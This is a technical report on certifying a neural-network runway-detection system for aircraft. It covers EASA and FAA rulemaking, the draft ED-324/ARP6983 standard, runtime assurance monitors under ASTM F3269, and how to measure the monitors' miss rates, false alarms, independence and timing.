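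The proposal is a general framework. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that EASA would issue a second proposal in 2026 to apply it to each aviation domain's regulations. Public comment on the first proposal closed in March 2026. In September, Ryan found that EASA had not yet published its responses and still described the second proposal as a future step.

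The rulemaking task builds on Issue 02 of the concept paper, so the twelve implementation objectives are probably the best guide to what EASA will ask about matching the inference model to the trained one. EASA's summaries of NPA 2025-07 do not mention instrumented execution.

EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper in June and asked for comments by 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and "advanced automation", in which a person may supervise remotely or not be present at all. The runway finder advises a pilot and is trained on labelled images before it flies, so these additions are less relevant to it than Issue 02.

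EASA's limit on software levels matters much more. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that the agency will at first accept machine learning only in items below Levels A and B, and only if training uses labelled examples and ends before the system enters service. If the safety assessment puts the runway finder's network at Level B, sanitizer evidence cannot exempt it from this limit. The team also cannot assign the network a lower level just because it is one part of a larger system.

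*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that no regulatory guidelines yet specify the tools and methods to use. Applicants can therefore propose a sanitizer as one way to meet the objectives, but they have to justify it without a precedent.

### ED-324/ARP6983 and the FAA

Industry and the authorities have been working on a common standard since 2019, through a joint committee of EUROCAE and the US standards body SAE. It will be published as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. EUROCAE held an open consultation on the draft in August and September 2025. At the time, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish the standard in June 2026, but the committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

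Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the draft as it stood in 2025, and warn that it may change. The first edition would cover only Levels C and D. The draft adds a layer of work on data, training and model verification above the existing standards, and leaves DO-178C unchanged for the software itself. Its process is W-shaped, like the one in EASA and Daedalean's *CoDANN II* (2021). The first half covers developing and verifying the trained model, and the second covers implementing and integrating it.

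According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the draft requires developers to preserve the trained model's performance when they implement the model on the real system. Developers have to assess this after integration, because they cannot verify it by checking each software or hardware item separately. A clean sanitizer run on the inference library alone would therefore not show that the implemented model matches the trained one, and the team would need to run the complete runway finder.

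The FAA has no equivalent of EASA's detailed objectives. It works case by case through issue papers, which record how an applicant will show compliance when existing methods do not fit. In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety, the FAA favours starting with simple, less critical functions, and its first approvals will be for models that do not change after deployment.

The FAA is concerned that ED-324/ARP6983 emphasises development processes over evaluation of the deployed system. The agency expects applicants to set requirements for characteristics such as the model's precision, expected error and sensitivity to small changes in its input, and to provide evidence that the deployed system meets them. This makes tests of the flight build especially important, since excellent results from the trained model alone would not be enough.

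Bezzecchi and colleagues do not mention instrumented execution in their account of either the draft standard or the FAA's approach.

### Approvals so far

The FAA and Collins Aerospace have agreed how the company can show compliance for an onboard neural network. The small network recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, replacing a calculation that needs much more computing power. Collins chose a Level D function so that it and the FAA could work out what evidence to use without much risk to safety. It submitted details of the network, its training data and its test results, and the FAA recorded the agreed means of compliance in an approved issue paper. This is a useful precedent, but the agreement does not itself approve the finished product.

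Daedalean was seeking Level C approval for a system that detects other aircraft in camera images. In June 2025, AIN's *Situational Intelligence Certifiable AI Empowering Pilots* reported that the FAA and EASA had completed two of four audits and that the company expected certification by the end of the year. Dubois's *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* suggested that EASA might first approve a system that warns pilots of a possible runway overrun.

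In October 2025, the US pilots' association AOPA wrote that no authority had yet certified safety-critical AI for civil aviation. No authority appears to have publicly announced such an approval since then. The runway team may therefore be among the first applicants to put a network through this process, and the authority will probably have more questions about the network than about the sanitizer.

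## Building and measuring runtime monitors for learned components

The runway finder's network will probably make some mistakes in flight that its tests did not reveal. When a runtime monitor detects one, it can remove the position from the pilot's display, slow the aircraft or hand control to a simpler system.

According to *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020), a presentation from Collins Aerospace, a monitor can watch the network's inputs, internal state and outputs, as well as the aircraft itself. What a monitor watches determines which mistakes it can catch. If the network mistakes a taxiway for the runway on a clear day, the image itself is normal, so a monitor that watches only the inputs will accept it. A monitor that compares the reported position with another sensor could catch the error.

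### Checking the output and switching to a backup

The simplest design compares the network's output, or the aircraft's movement, with limits that engineers set in advance. US Air Force F-16s already carry a monitor of this kind, which the standards body ASTM describes in its *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). When the aircraft is about to hit the ground, an autopilot takes over from the pilot, performs a recovery manoeuvre and returns control once the flight path is clear. The monitor does not have to identify why the pilot was flying towards the ground, and it would not have to if a neural network were flying.

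The runway finder could use satellite navigation (GPS) for a similar check:

1. Take the position that the network computed from an image and the GPS position at the same moment.
2. Convert both to a distance from the runway centreline.
3. If the two distances differ by more than 30 metres for three images in a row, remove the network's position from the display and warn the pilot.
4. Restore the position only after 50 images in a row agree to within 20 metres.

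This rule would catch a taxiway 150 metres from the runway, but not a position that is wrong by 15 metres. The stricter limit in step 4 keeps the position from switching on and off repeatedly when the difference stays close to 30 metres.

Collins Aerospace demonstrated a more elaborate version on a taxiing aircraft. A network estimated the position of the centreline from camera images, and the aircraft steered by that estimate. The monitor independently calculated the aircraft's distance from the centreline. It used GPS by default, conventional image processing if GPS was missing or less accurate, and inertial sensors if neither was available.

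The monitor then chose normal speed, slow or halt based on the aircraft's current position and where it would stop if it braked. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to improve its estimate, so the aircraft stops on the runway less often.

To provoke failures, the engineers trained one network only on morning images and tested it at 4 p.m., and trained another only on afternoon images and tested it at noon. The monitor intervened and kept the aircraft safe. This is good evidence that the design can work, but Cofer reports no rates of missed failures or false alarms. The failures of a badly trained network may also be easier to detect than the occasional failures of a good one.

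### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Test results for a network apply only to images like those in the tests. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a report by EASA and Daedalean, therefore treats a detector of unfamiliar inputs as an essential part of the system. A colour image of 512 × 512 pixels contains 786,432 numbers, too many to compare directly with the training data, so detectors first reduce each image to a few numbers.

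Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, built such a detector for runway images. It works as follows:

1. Before the flight, compute four properties of every training image: its brightness, its colour saturation, its entropy (roughly, how varied its pixels are) and the amount of edges in it.
2. Fit a statistical distribution to each property and set limits that exclude the most extreme values, such as the outer 1%.
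3. In flight, compute the same four properties for each new image.
4. Reject the image if any property is outside its limits.

The limits guarantee some false alarms. If each of the four limits excludes 1% of ordinary images and the properties are independent, the detector will reject 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9%, of them. At ten images a second, that is about 1,400 rejections an hour.

Averages over a whole image can also hide a problem in one part of it, such as sun glare on the runway alone, so Cima and colleagues suggest computing the properties for separate regions too. They also warn against relying on software that corrects image brightness, because a very dark image may still lack detail after correction. The runway team should therefore run its detector on the original image.

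An autoencoder can detect unusual content that these simple properties miss. It is a neural network that compresses an image into a short code and then tries to reconstruct the image from the code. It learns to reconstruct only images like its training data, so the monitor rejects an image if the reconstruction differs from the original by more than a set amount. However, the team then has a second network to justify. Collins Aerospace included an autoencoder in its taxiing demonstration but did not trust it to enforce safety.

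Dario and colleagues also built a separate check on operating conditions. It uses the aircraft's other sensors to confirm that the aircraft is between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, within 4° of the centreline, rolled by no more than 10°, and within similar limits for its other angles. The rule is easy to state and test. They also applied it to the 12,212 training images before training and kept only the 64% that met these conditions.

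### Checking confidence and internal activations

Most networks that detect objects give each detection a confidence score between 0 and 1. The simplest monitor rejects any detection whose score is below a threshold, such as 0.7.

This works well only if the scores are calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 70% of the detections with a score of 0.7 are correct. Cima and colleagues note that modern networks are often poorly calibrated. Engineers can rescale the scores after training, but a network may still give very high scores to wrong detections in an image unlike any in its training data.

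A monitor can instead look at the network's activations, the numbers that its layers compute on the way to an answer. Dario and colleagues used a "box" monitor:

1. Run the trained network on the training images and keep only the correct detections.
2. For each one, record the values in the layer just before the output.
3. Sort these sets of values into groups, and draw a box around each group by noting the smallest and largest value in every dimension.
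4. In flight, reject a detection if its values are outside every box.

Suppose the layer has only two values, and the single box covers 2.1 to 3.8 for the first and −0.5 to 0.4 for the second. A detection with values 3.0 and 0.2 passes, but one with values 3.0 and 1.2 fails, even if its confidence score is high.

**Geometry** provides a stronger check on the network's confidence. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, from Stanford and Airbus, trained a network to find the four corners of a runway and estimate its own uncertainty about each one. They adapted a method that GPS receivers use to find faulty satellite signals:

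1. The network gives the image coordinates of each corner and an uncertainty for each coordinate.
2. The software finds the aircraft position and orientation that best fit all four corners.
3. It calculates where the corners would appear in the image from there.
4. It divides each difference between the two sets of coordinates by the network's uncertainty, squares the results and adds them up, with a correction for the fitting in step 2.
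5. It rejects the image if the total exceeds a threshold.

The check is possible because the four corners supply eight coordinates, two more than the six unknowns in position and orientation. If the uncertainties are right and the errors follow a normal distribution, the total will exceed 13.8 by chance in one image out of 1,000. A team that accepts that false alarm rate would set the threshold at 13.8.

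The network was trained on 10,093 images and evaluated on 1,261. The average error was between 0.5 and 0.8 pixels, depending on the network's design, and all versions processed 30 to 60 images a second on a laptop. In one failure, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. No aircraft position was consistent with all four corners, so the total exceeded the threshold. Introducing the same error into the other images produced totals clearly separate from those for ordinary images.

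That result is encouraging for one large error, but it does not show how well the method detects an error of 20 metres. The experiment also used images cropped around the known position of the runway, which a real system would have to find.

The false alarm rate also depends on the network's uncertainty estimates, which Valentin and colleagues found were about 20% too small. Without a correction, the rate at a threshold of 13.8 would rise from 1 in 1,000 to about 8 in 1,000.

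### Backup switching under ASTM F3269

Runtime assurance is the use of a monitor and a backup to keep a system safe when engineers cannot fully verify one of its parts. ASTM's standard for it, F3269, calls that part the complex function, which could be a neural network or a commercial product with no certification evidence. Around it the designer puts four components:

- **Input manager:** checks incoming data for invalid or inconsistent values before the other components use them.
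- **Safety monitor:** compares the complex function or the aircraft with a limit.
- **Recovery function:** provides a safe alternative output.
- **Switch:** passes on either the complex function's output or the recovery function's, and never both.

ASTM wrote the standard with drones in mind, but it may also apply to crewed aircraft. A human can serve as the recovery function. For the runway finder, recovery could mean removing the position and letting the pilot land by eye or with other instruments.

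The standard distinguishes the boundary that the aircraft must never cross from the threshold at which the monitor acts. The gap between them must cover every delay, from reading the sensors to completing the recovery. Suppose a taxiing aircraft must stay within 10 metres of the centreline and could drift sideways at 1 metre per second. The monitor takes 0.5 seconds to detect the drift, the switch takes 0.5 seconds, and the aircraft takes 3 seconds to stop. The aircraft could drift 4 metres in those 4 seconds, and its measured position might be wrong by 1 metre, so the threshold must be 10 − 4 − 1 = 5 metres from the centreline.

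The designer must also work out the coverage, which is the set of conditions where at least one monitor and at least one recovery function both work:

coverage = (conditions with a working monitor) ∩ (conditions with a working recovery)

ASTM allows the system to operate only inside this set of conditions. If the runway finder's monitor needs GPS and its recovery needs a pilot who can see the runway, the team cannot use the system in thick fog or where GPS is unreliable, even though pilots would most want help in those conditions.

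The standard also tells designers to avoid frequent switching, set an acceptable false alarm rate, and not use a monitor to excuse a poorly designed complex function.

### Whether a monitor can lower the network's level

Runtime assurance is attractive because the strictest requirements might apply to the monitor and backup instead of the network. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain that the applicant first determines the assurance level the function would need, then develops the monitor, switch and backup to that level. If a failure of the function would call for Level A, all three must meet Level A, but the network need not.

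DO-178C uses similar reasoning for safety monitoring. The monitored software can have the software level for loss of the function instead of the higher level for a wrong output. The monitor must then have that higher level, cover the relevant failures, and not fail for the same reason as the software it monitors.

The hazard assessment for Daedalean's traffic detector shows how much difference this could make. Cima and colleagues classified the detector's failures for a system that advises a pilot and for one that flies the aircraft by itself. The table gives the worst case for each system.

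| Failure | Warning given? | Advises a pilot | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| No traffic detection | Yes | Minor | Hazardous |
| No traffic detection | No | Hazardous | Catastrophic |
| Wrong traffic information | Yes | Minor | Hazardous |
| Wrong traffic information | No | Hazardous | Catastrophic |

In the pilot's version, a reliable warning reduces the failure from hazardous to minor, which corresponds to a change from Level B to Level D. If the runway finder had the same classifications, a Level B monitor might allow a Level D network, and EASA's initial limit on machine learning would no longer rule out the network.

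Cima and colleagues, several of whom work for EASA, reject this approach for networks with complex tasks. They argue that the network, the software that tracks its outputs and the detector of unfamiliar inputs should together have a high level, which an external monitor cannot reduce. They give several reasons:

- There may be no simple recovery. A taxiing aircraft can brake, but standing still on an active runway is not safe.
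- The monitor may have to be as complicated as the network. Recognising that another aircraft is on the runway is a hard vision problem in its own right.
- Switching adds new behaviour that engineers have to analyse, and it could make the whole system less safe.
- Even a perfect monitor only detects that the network has failed. It does not make the network do its job.

The report's criticism concerns the 2017 edition of F3269, which it says EASA had not recognised as an acceptable means of compliance. ASTM has since replaced that edition, but the 2021 edition keeps the same basic design, so the objections still apply. The report is not binding on EASA, and was co-written by employees of a company that sells neural networks for aircraft. It leaves open whether future work could find a way to give credit for runtime assurance.

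The objection about complexity is the hardest to answer, and Cofer, who favours runtime assurance, raises it too. For the runway finder, GPS is a fairly simple monitor and the pilot is a plausible backup. The team would still have to show that the GPS check catches every error large enough to be hazardous. If a 15-metre error is hazardous on a narrow runway, a check with a 30-metre limit would miss it, and the team could not use that check to justify a lower level for the network. The team should settle the network's level with the authority before it designs the system around a monitor.

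### The monitor's own requirements and tests

As part of the flight build, the monitor needs its own requirements, code reviews, tests and structural coverage, as well as a share of the processor's time. For the GPS check, some of the requirements and tests might be:

| Requirement | Test |
|---|---|
| Remove the position after three images in a row with a difference above 30 m | Supply differences of 31, 31 and 29 m, then 31, 31 and 31 m. Only the second set should remove the position |
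| Warn the pilot within 0.5 s of the third image | Measure the time on the target computer with the heaviest expected load |
| Tell the pilot that monitoring is unavailable if GPS data are missing, old or invalid | Disconnect the receiver, repeat an old message and send an invalid number |

The last test could reveal a serious error in code as simple as this:

```c
if (fabs(network_pos - gps_pos) > 30.0)
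    alarms++;
```

Suppose an earlier division of zero by zero sets `network_pos` to the special value "not a number". On an ordinary processor, any greater-than comparison with that value is false, so the monitor accepts a meaningless position. ASTM's input manager exists partly to catch such values.

Monitors that learn their limits from data are harder to specify. The requirement needs a specific limit, such as "reject any image with an average brightness below 0.18", because "reject unfamiliar images" can't be tested. The team can then verify that the code applies the limit correctly and that nobody has changed the stored value. The team must separately estimate how often the limit catches the network's mistakes, using images that it did not use to set the limit.

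### Missed failures and false alarms

For each image, a monitor accepts or rejects the learned component's output, which may be right or wrong, so there are four possible results. The missed-failure rate is the share of wrong outputs the monitor accepts, and the false alarm rate is the share of right outputs it rejects. Neither rate means much alone, because a monitor that rejects every output misses no failures, and one that accepts every output raises no false alarms.

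Dario and colleagues measured both for their three monitors, using a small object-detection network and 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in the training data. They counted an image as wrong if the network missed the runway, placed its outline inaccurately or reported an extra runway. The network was wrong on about 202 images in every 1,000. The table shows how the monitors handled those 202 images and the 798 that the network got right.

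| Monitor | Wrong and rejected | Wrong but accepted | Right but rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 202 | 0 |
| Operating conditions | 46 | 156 | 159 |
| Unfamiliar inputs | 41 | 161 | 150 |
| Activations (box) | 40 | 162 | 66 |
| All three | 97 | 105 | 311 |

With all three monitors, the system still accepted 52% of the wrong outputs and rejected 39% of the correct ones. About three quarters of the outputs it rejected were correct.

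Together, the three monitors caught only about 15 more errors than random rejection would have. They rejected 408 of 1,000 images and caught 97 of the 202 errors, while rejecting 408 images at random would have caught about 82. The box monitor did best by this measure, catching 40 errors when the same number of random rejections would have caught about 21. The other two were barely better than chance on these images.

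Some of the "right but rejected" images were outside the operating conditions, where the system should not be used anyway, and Dario and colleagues chose simple monitors to illustrate their categories. They still conclude that the monitors reject too many good images for use in safety-critical systems. The runway team should not assume that adding a published monitor to its network will provide much protection.

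The monitors for operating conditions and unfamiliar inputs exist mainly to catch unusual situations, so the researchers also tested the unfamiliar-input monitor on damaged images. With strong artificial brightness, the network was wrong on 605 of 1,000 images, and the monitor rejected all 1,000, including the 395 the network got right. With moderate fog, it caught 199 of the network's 261 errors but also rejected 587 of the 739 correct images.

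### From images to flight hours

A false alarm rate that looks small for one image can be unacceptable in flight. Suppose a monitor wrongly rejects 0.1% of images:

- At one image a second, it checks 3,600 images an hour and gives 3,600 × 0.001 = 3.6 false alarms an hour.
- At ten images a second, it checks 36,000 images and gives 36 false alarms an hour.

A three-minute approach produces 1,800 images at the higher rate. If false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one during the approach is 1 − 0.999¹⁸⁰⁰, or about 83%. Pilots would soon learn to ignore the warning. False alarms can also be dangerous because they distract the crew. The traffic detector's hazard assessment classifies unwanted alerts near the ground as major for this reason, since they occur during take-off and landing.

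To limit false alarms to one in 1,000 approaches, the monitor could wrongly reject only about one image in 1.8 million. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 approaches without a false alarm, which is possible in simulation but expensive in an aircraft.

Waiting for several alarms in a row reduces the number of false ones. If each image had an independent 0.1% chance of causing a false alarm, the chance of three in a row would be one in a billion. But images taken a tenth of a second apart are almost identical, so whatever causes a false alarm in one will often cause another in the next. The team should measure the rate of consecutive false alarms on recorded flights instead of multiplying the rates for single images.

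Waiting for three images in a row adds a delay of 0.2 seconds at ten images a second, during which an aircraft flying at 70 metres per second travels 14 metres. At one image a second, the delay is 2 seconds and the aircraft travels 140 metres. The team should measure the whole delay, from the first dangerous output to the moment when the pilot or backup has control, and compare the longest result with the time available before touchdown.

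Waiting for repeated alarms can also miss intermittent failures. If the network is wrong in two images out of every three, a rule that requires three alarms in a row may never trigger. A rule that triggers on, for example, any three alarms in the last five images is safer, although it gives more false alarms.

### Why the monitor must fail independently

Suppose the network produces a dangerous output 0.001 times an hour, and tests show that the monitor misses 5% of such outputs. The remaining rate is:

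0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005 per hour

Now suppose that half of the network's failures happen when the sun is low and shines into the camera. The monitor uses the same camera and misses 95% of failures in those conditions, though it still misses only 5% in others. On average it misses (0.5 × 0.95) + (0.5 × 0.05) = 50%, and the remaining rate is:

0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005 per hour

The system is ten times as dangerous as the first calculation suggests. If the test images include no low sun, the team will measure a miss rate of 5% and never notice the difference. (These numbers are invented, but even the lower result is five times the usual limit for a major failure, 0.00001 per hour.)

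Dario and colleagues found a real case of this. On ordinary images, their box monitor caught 20% of the network's errors. With heavy noise added, the network was wrong on 816 of 1,000 images, and the box monitor caught only 47 of those errors, or 6%. The box monitor depends on values that the network computes, so the noise disturbed it as well. The detector of unfamiliar inputs, which does not use the network, caught all 816. But it caught only 60 of 386 errors with a medium frosted-glass blur, so the team cannot rely on it alone either.

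The geometric check by Valentin and colleagues has a similar limit. If the errors in all four corners are perfectly correlated, the corners can fit a plausible but wrong aircraft position, and the check cannot find the fault. For example, if a loose camera mount shifts the whole image slightly to the right, the corners still form a runway of the right shape, as viewed from an aircraft pointing slightly further left.

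GPS would not share either problem, since it uses neither the camera nor the network. But the team must also look for common causes in the software. If the monitor runs in the same partition as the inference code, an out-of-bounds write by that code could overwrite the monitor's 30-metre limit with a much larger number, and the monitor would accept wrong positions. Putting the monitor in its own ARINC 653 partition prevents this, and ASTM recommends partitioning for runtime assurance in general.

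The team can test whether the monitor shares the network's weaknesses by grouping the network's failures by condition, such as low sun, rain, noise or runway type, and measuring the monitor's miss rate for each. The team should focus most on the conditions in which the network fails most often, even if they are rare in the test set.

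## Whether the argument for instrumented tests extends to runtime monitors

A sanitizer and a runtime monitor both check a program while it runs and report when a condition fails. The runway team might therefore want to extend the sanitizer argument to the monitor and conclude that the network must work, since the monitor ran during every test and raised no alarm. To check whether this follows, it helps to write out the sanitizer argument as separate premises, much as NASA wrote out the implicit arguments of DO-178C in a report for the FAA.

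### The sanitizer argument, premise by premise

1. The checks detect a defined class of error.
2. The tests exercise the code adequately.
3. The instrumented build and the flight build behave alike where it matters.
4. Therefore, if the instrumented build runs without a report, the flight build makes no error of that class in the same tests.

A monitor can fit this argument in two ways. The team might add it to a test build and remove it before flight, like a sanitizer, or leave it in the flight software.

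| Step | Sanitizer | Monitor used only in tests | Monitor that flies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defined errors | Yes, once the team lists the accesses it covers | Depends on what it monitors | Depends on what it monitors |
| Adequate tests | Requirements-based tests with structural coverage | Images that represent the operating conditions | The same images, plus ordinary tests of the monitor's code |
| Equivalent builds | Needed | Needed | Not needed, because the tested build contains the monitor |
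| Subject of the conclusion | Memory errors in the program | Behaviour of the network | Behaviour of the network and monitor together |

### Defining a perception error

Two engineers given the same C code and input will agree on whether a write went outside its array. The team must decide how to classify a few cases, such as a write that runs from one field of a structure into the next, but it can do this once and record the decision.

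A wrong perception is harder to define. Dario and colleagues compared the box their network drew around a runway with the correct box. They divided the area where the boxes overlap by the total area they cover, and counted the result as correct only if the ratio was at least 0.7, although most applications use 0.5. Suppose the network draws a box of the right size, 100 pixels wide, but 20 pixels too far to the right. The overlap is 80 pixels wide and the two boxes together cover 120, so the ratio is 0.67. That output fails at the 0.7 threshold but passes at 0.5, and the team can't tell from either result whether the aircraft would miss the runway.

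"Unfamiliar" is even vaguer, because the training images are a sample of a much wider range of scenes, and nobody can say exactly where that range ends. In practice, the detector's threshold defines the term. Even an exact definition would not identify the network's errors, because a network can process some unfamiliar images correctly and fail on familiar ones.

How good a monitor appears also depends on how the team scores errors, as Guerin, Ferreira and Delmas (2022) showed in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*. Their method requires evaluators to state how each prediction affects later hazards and performance. If the runway finder gives a wrong position three nautical miles out, the pilot has time to notice, but not if it makes the same error just before touchdown. A score that counts both errors equally could make a dangerous monitor look acceptable.

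Sanitizers and runtime monitors also differ in why a team would run them. *Dynamic Analysis of ARINC 653 RTOS with LLVM* describes sanitizers as automatic "oracles", meaning that they detect errors without an engineer having to supply the right answer. This is valuable because a memory error often leaves the output unchanged. But if the team tests its network on labelled images, it already knows the right position for each one, and comparing the output with the label is better than relying on a monitor. A test-only monitor is more useful on unlabelled recordings, where it can flag images for an engineer to inspect.

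### How much a quiet monitor proves

Running a network on a single image can execute all of its inference code, so structural coverage cannot show that the team has tested the network adequately. The test images have to represent the runways, light and weather that the aircraft will meet. As Cima and colleagues argue, a monitor that runs in flight can help by rejecting images outside the tested conditions, where the test results may not apply.

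The monitor's silence is much weaker evidence. Suppose the team runs 3,000 independent, unlabelled images and gets no alarms. By a standard statistical rule, it can be 95% confident that the monitor raises an alarm on no more than about one image in 1,000. The team wants to know how often the network is wrong, though, and that also depends on the monitor's miss rate:

highest plausible error rate = highest plausible alarm rate / (1 − miss rate)

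| Miss rate | Highest plausible error rate of the network |
|---|---|
| 5% | About 1 in 950 images |
| 50% | 1 in 500 |
| 95% | 1 in 50 |
| Unknown | No useful limit |

The three monitors that Dario and colleagues combined missed about half of the network's errors, so the second row is a realistic case.

Measuring the miss rate takes a lot of data. To show with 95% confidence that it is below 5%, the team needs 59 independent network errors, and the monitor must catch all of them. If the network is wrong on one image in 10,000, the team would have to label about 590,000 images to find that many. The team could instead create errors by damaging images, but a monitor that catches errors caused by artificial fog may still miss those that happen on clear days.

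The result also applies only to the network that the team tested. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) simulated a car driven by a neural network, with a separate monitor that could brake. They found that more training could improve the driving but make the monitor less effective, because a larger share of the remaining hazards were of kinds the monitor could not handle.

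An example with invented numbers shows how the whole system could become more dangerous. Suppose the monitor catches every sudden error and misses every gradual one:

| Version of the network | Sudden errors | Gradual errors | Errors caught | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 90 | 10 | 90% | 10 |
| After retraining | 5 | 15 | 25% | 15 |

The retrained network makes 20 errors instead of 100, but 15 now get past the monitor instead of 10. The runway team should therefore measure the miss rate again whenever it retrains the network, even if nobody has changed the monitor.

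### Monitors used only in tests

If the team removes the monitor before flight, it has to show that the monitor did not hide or introduce an error. Hayhurst and colleagues ask for the same when a team adds coverage probes, and the same comparison of builds works for monitors.

A monitor that only reads data can still affect the result by changing when inference starts. Suppose the test monitor spends 8 ms examining each image before inference, and the camera is still writing the last rows of the image during the first 3 ms. With the monitor, the network always receives a complete image. When the team removes the monitor for flight, inference starts 8 ms earlier, and the network may read some rows that still belong to the previous image, a timing error that the monitor's delay concealed during testing.

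A monitor that reads internal activations may also change how the program uses memory. Inference libraries reuse memory between layers, so the monitor has to copy the activations before the library overwrites them or make the library keep them longer. Keeping them longer could hide an error in the library's plan for reusing memory.

### Monitors that fly

With a flown monitor, the team can run its tests on the flight build and doesn't need the equivalence premise, provided that the monitor is the same in testing and in flight. If the team turns on detailed logging for the tests or loosens a threshold before delivery, it needs the premise again, because the tested build differs from the one on the aircraft.

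The team still has to show that the test conditions resemble real flights. A monitor that works on recorded images may behave differently with a vibrating camera, even if every byte of the software is identical.

Flying the monitor avoids the equivalence argument, but it makes the monitor's overhead and errors part of the product. A false alarm in flight can take away a correct position during an approach, which is more serious than the engineering time lost to a sanitizer's false alarm. For systems under the industrial safety standard IEC 61508, *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) proposes much the same rule as ASTM, that the monitor takes on the level originally assigned to the learned component.

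The two kinds of log should also be read differently. A sanitizer campaign should end with no reports, because the team fixes each error and reruns the tests. A flown monitor should raise alarms during its tests, because otherwise the team has no evidence that it would respond to a failure.

### Monitors with exact properties

The objection about definitions does not apply to every monitor. Many safety properties are as precise as an array bound and can be stated without mentioning neural networks.

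A runtime monitor can check whether two aircraft are "well clear" of each other. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of this rule for drones. The horizontal part of the rule fails if the aircraft are already too close, or if they will be too close at their nearest point and will reach it too soon. The vertical part uses the height difference and the time until the heights match. The monitor raises an alarm only if both parts fail.

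For the horizontal part, let s be the position of one aircraft relative to the other and v its relative velocity. The time to the nearest point is:

time = −(s · v) / (v · v)

Suppose the other aircraft is 3,000 metres ahead and 300 metres to the right, and the gap ahead is closing at 100 metres per second. The two aircraft will be closest in 300,000 / 10,000 = 30 seconds, when they will be 300 metres apart horizontally. Both values are below the limits of 35 seconds and 600 metres, so the horizontal part of the check fails. If their heights differ by 50 metres and the limit is 140, the vertical part fails too, and any two engineers with these numbers would agree that the monitor should raise an alarm.

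If a property is exact, it is also possible to prove that the monitor's code is correct. Scott and colleagues did this for Copilot, a language for writing monitors that NASA uses on experimental vehicles. Copilot's compiler translates each monitor into C that needs only a fixed amount of memory. Their tool, CopilotVerifier, then proves that the C program triggers the same alarms as the original specification, with the same values, for every possible input. While building it, they found several bugs in Copilot, including memory errors. In one case, the C code for the sign function returned 1 for zero instead of 0.

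NASA's Langley Research Center has flown monitors checked in this way on drones. The monitors warned of dangerous mode changes, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal, before the changes happened. To justify the flights, the engineers supplied the proof and the results of random tests in which the monitors did not crash. They also supplied evidence, from random tests and memory measurements, that the monitors used limited time and memory. This is a good model for the runway team, although it supported experimental flights rather than the certification of an airliner.

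The proof covers only the code that Clang produces with optimisation turned off, so it relies on the compiler to optimise the flight version correctly. By default, it checks that the specification and the C code perform the same floating-point operations in the same order, but not that the results are accurate. It also does not show that the team chose the right property to monitor. If another neural network supplies the wrong position for the other aircraft, even a monitor that implements its specification perfectly will give the wrong result.

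### Why simplicity can earn more credit

A simple monitor has another advantage. The failure rates of a network and its monitor cannot simply be multiplied, because both may fail in the same difficult conditions. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a multiplication that is valid. It uses the probability that the monitor has any design flaw at all:

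probability that the system fails ≤ (probability that the network fails) × (probability that the monitor is imperfect)

A perfect monitor catches every dangerous output, so the system can fail only if the network fails and the monitor has a flaw. In the worst case, a flawed monitor misses every dangerous output. Whether the monitor has a flaw does not depend on which approach the aircraft is flying. Once the probability of a network failure and the probability of a monitor flaw are known, multiplying them therefore gives the worst-case probability that the system fails.

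Suppose the network fails dangerously on one approach in 1,000, and the evidence supports a 1% chance that the monitor is imperfect. The system then fails on no more than one approach in 100,000. The idea came from the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. One is complex, with about 100,000 lines of code, and the other is hard-wired and much simpler.

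This argument supports the GPS check much more than it supports a detector of unfamiliar images. A proof and thorough tests could make it plausible that the GPS check has no design flaw, as long as its 30-metre limit covers every dangerous error. The detector is known to miss errors, so its probability of being imperfect is 1, and the formula gives no improvement over the network alone.

The 1% is hard to justify. An assessor who has misunderstood the hazard may be too optimistic about both the network and the monitor, so Littlewood and Rushby add a more conservative calculation to allow for this. They analyse unwanted activations separately, because a monitor that never misses a failure can still intervene when it should not. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extended the work to channels that are only "quasi-perfect" in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*.

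### When the monitor makes the software late

Even a monitor with perfect logic can cause a failure by using too much time. Suppose the runway finder has 50 ms to deal with each image. Inference takes 32 ms, other processing takes 6 ms and the monitor takes 8 ms, for a total of 46 ms. Then an application on another processor core starts using memory heavily, and inference slows by 15%. (These numbers are invented.)

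| Case | Inference | Processing | Monitor | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interference | 32 ms | 6 ms | 8 ms | 46 ms | 4 ms to spare |
| Inference slows by 15% | 36.8 ms | 6 ms | 8 ms | 50.8 ms | 0.8 ms late |
| The same, without the monitor | 36.8 ms | 6 ms | – | 42.8 ms | 7.2 ms to spare |
| Everything slows by 15% | 36.8 ms | 6.9 ms | 9.2 ms | 52.9 ms | 2.9 ms late |

With the monitor, inference can slow by at most (50 − 6 − 8) / 32 − 1 = 12.5%, compared with 37.5% without it. If the monitor runs in flight, the late result in the second row is a real failure, and slowing the clock, as the JetOS developers did for sanitizers, would hide it. If the monitor is used only for testing, that late result would never happen in flight.

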